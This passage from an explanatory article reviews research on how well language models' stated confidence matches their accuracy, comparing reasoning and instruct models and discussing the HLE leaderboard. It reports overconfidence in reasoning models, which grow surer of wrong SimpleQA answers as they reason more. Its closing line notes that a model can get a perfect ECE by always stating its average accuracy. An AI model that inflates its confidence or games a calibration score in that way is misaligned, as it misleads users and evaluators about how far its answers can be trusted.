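Mistakes in the answer key matter less. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. These subjects make up about 18% of HLE, so such mistakes would affect at most about 5% of the test, though errors in other subjects would add to this.

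Scale's calibration errors also seem slightly too low. An RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, but o1's error is 0.83 and the difference is 0.85. o3-mini and o4-mini have similar discrepancies. All three discrepancies are too small to affect the comparisons above.

### Reasoning models compared with instruct models

Many recent models generate a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and this can include examining doubts before they state a confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models from the same families. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier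 score and AUROC.

Six of the 36 results are doubtful because the paper prints identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode on all six datasets. Excluding both models, the count is 21 of 24. The table shows two of the remaining pairs. NonambigQA contains the unambiguous questions from Natural Questions.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE as a share of error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
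| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 46% | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 15% | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 45% | 0.675 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 16% | 0.777 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 51.7% | 0.297 | 61% | 0.720 |
| NonambigQA | R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 49.1% | 0.195 | 38% | 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-4 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 68% | 0.643 |
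| NonambigQA | GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 57.0% | 0.209 | 49% | 0.721 |

Accuracy can't explain these differences. On TriviaQA it barely changed, and on NonambigQA the reasoning models were less accurate but still had lower ECE. Their AUROC was also higher, so their stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

In the three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had a higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues found that these models usually stated 95% confidence, but dropped to 85% when the answer they had worked out was not among the options, which showed that it was wrong.

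To find out what caused the improvement, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked for its confidence again. Removing the passages where the model considered alternatives or backtracked raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing the passage about its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but also raised AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. The hedging phrases therefore affected the level of the stated confidence more than they helped the model identify errors.

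Non-reasoning models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA, while its accuracy rose by less than three points. Its weights did not change, so at least some of the benefit comes from the text a model generates before it states its confidence. None of these experiments included a base model or measured whether the underlying probabilities had become better calibrated.

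### Why another study found reasoning models overconfident

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They measured the stated confidence of four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when wrong. They looked well calibrated on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where they were highly accurate, but their calibration was much worse on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and on SimpleQA.

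For three of the models, calibration error had an almost perfect negative correlation with accuracy across datasets. A model that stated about the same high confidence on every dataset would produce this pattern. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, which suggests that its confidence adjusted more to each dataset's difficulty. However, each correlation is based on only five datasets.

The two studies mostly measured different things, so their findings can both be true. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable instruct models, while Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models and found them overconfident. Even in Yoon and colleagues' results, R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated a confidence below 55%, and its ECE was nearly five times as high on NonambigQA as on TriviaQA, where it was much more accurate.

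The two groups also seem to disagree on whether more reasoning improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at regular points and found that stated confidence became better calibrated as the reasoning went on. Mei and colleagues varied how much reasoning Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini could do, and averaged the results. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident at every level, average confidence must have risen by about 5 points. This rise would have cancelled about half of the reduction in ECE that came from higher accuracy.

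On SimpleQA, more reasoning increased accuracy slightly but increased ECE much more. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't work it out, but it can generate more arguments for its guess.

Yoon and colleagues similarly found that calibration didn't necessarily improve when they added the word "Wait" to make models continue past the point where they would normally have stopped. Together with the editing experiment, this suggests that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. Neither study tested this directly by applying both methods to the same models and questions.

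Mei and colleagues also started a new session in which each model looked for flaws in its earlier reasoning, then stated its confidence in its original answer. The procedure improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### What outsiders can't test

Repeating the GPT-4 comparison on a new flagship model requires access to the base model and to the probabilities of the answer labels. Mei and colleagues used the models' stated confidence because leading closed reasoning models generally don't give users token probabilities.

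Without the base model, researchers can't tell how much of a finished model's calibration error comes from post-training. A high error on HLE could mean that post-training inflated the model's confidence, or that the base model would have been overconfident on the same questions. They also can't use the base model as a reference for correcting the finished one, although another company's base model can sometimes take its place.

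Without token probabilities, researchers can't measure option probabilities or P(True). They also can't easily tell whether post-training has erased a difference in confidence or only compressed it, because in both cases nearly every sampled response may give the same answer.

Repeated sampling can still provide a rough measure of semantic confidence. Han and colleagues note that it was better calibrated than stated confidence on SimpleQA in the 2024 study that introduced the test. But they estimate that it would need about 100 times as much computation on hard reasoning tests. It is also imprecise when the probability is near 1, since 50 identical responses are consistent with any probability above about 0.94. Some services don't let users set the temperature, so the samples may not reflect the model's unaltered probabilities.

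### Does calibration get worse because nobody measures it?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers damage calibration while improving accuracy because they optimise what they measure and rarely measure calibration. The resulting overconfidence harms people who trust a wrong answer, and in a system of several AI agents, one agent's overconfident mistake can carry over into the next agent's work. Researchers also use models to grade other models and to write training data, usually without checking whether the models' confidence in that work is justified.

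Some researchers propose including a calibration score with every benchmark result, adding a column for it to leaderboards, and having reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Most benchmarks already mark answers as right or wrong, so they only need to add a confidence for each answer. For open-ended text, they acknowledge that researchers still have to work out what counts as a correct response and how to define the model's confidence in it.

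The case for reporting calibration is strong whether or not a lack of measurement caused poor calibration in released models. The evidence that it did is mixed. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss of calibration and published the result in 2023, but no later report shows that OpenAI fixed it. Base models also became well calibrated without anyone adding a calibration score to pretraining, so calibration does not always get worse when developers ignore it.

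HLE partly tests the proposal, because its leaderboard has included calibration errors since 2025 and its creators stress their importance. The highest-ranked model was still closer to constant certainty in November 2026 than its predecessor was in August 2025. This is weak evidence, since it compares two models on one test and developers may pay little attention to the calibration scores. But it suggests that publishing these scores has limited effect when accuracy alone determines the ranking.

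A narrower version of the argument fits the evidence better. Training and model selection reward accuracy, and developers who don't measure calibration won't notice the resulting loss of it. Experiments with RLCR have shown that stated confidence can become much better calibrated when it counts towards the reward. Measuring calibration could have a similar effect if developers used the results to choose training methods or decide which models to release.

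In that case, the choice of score would matter, since a model can get a perfect ECE by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.
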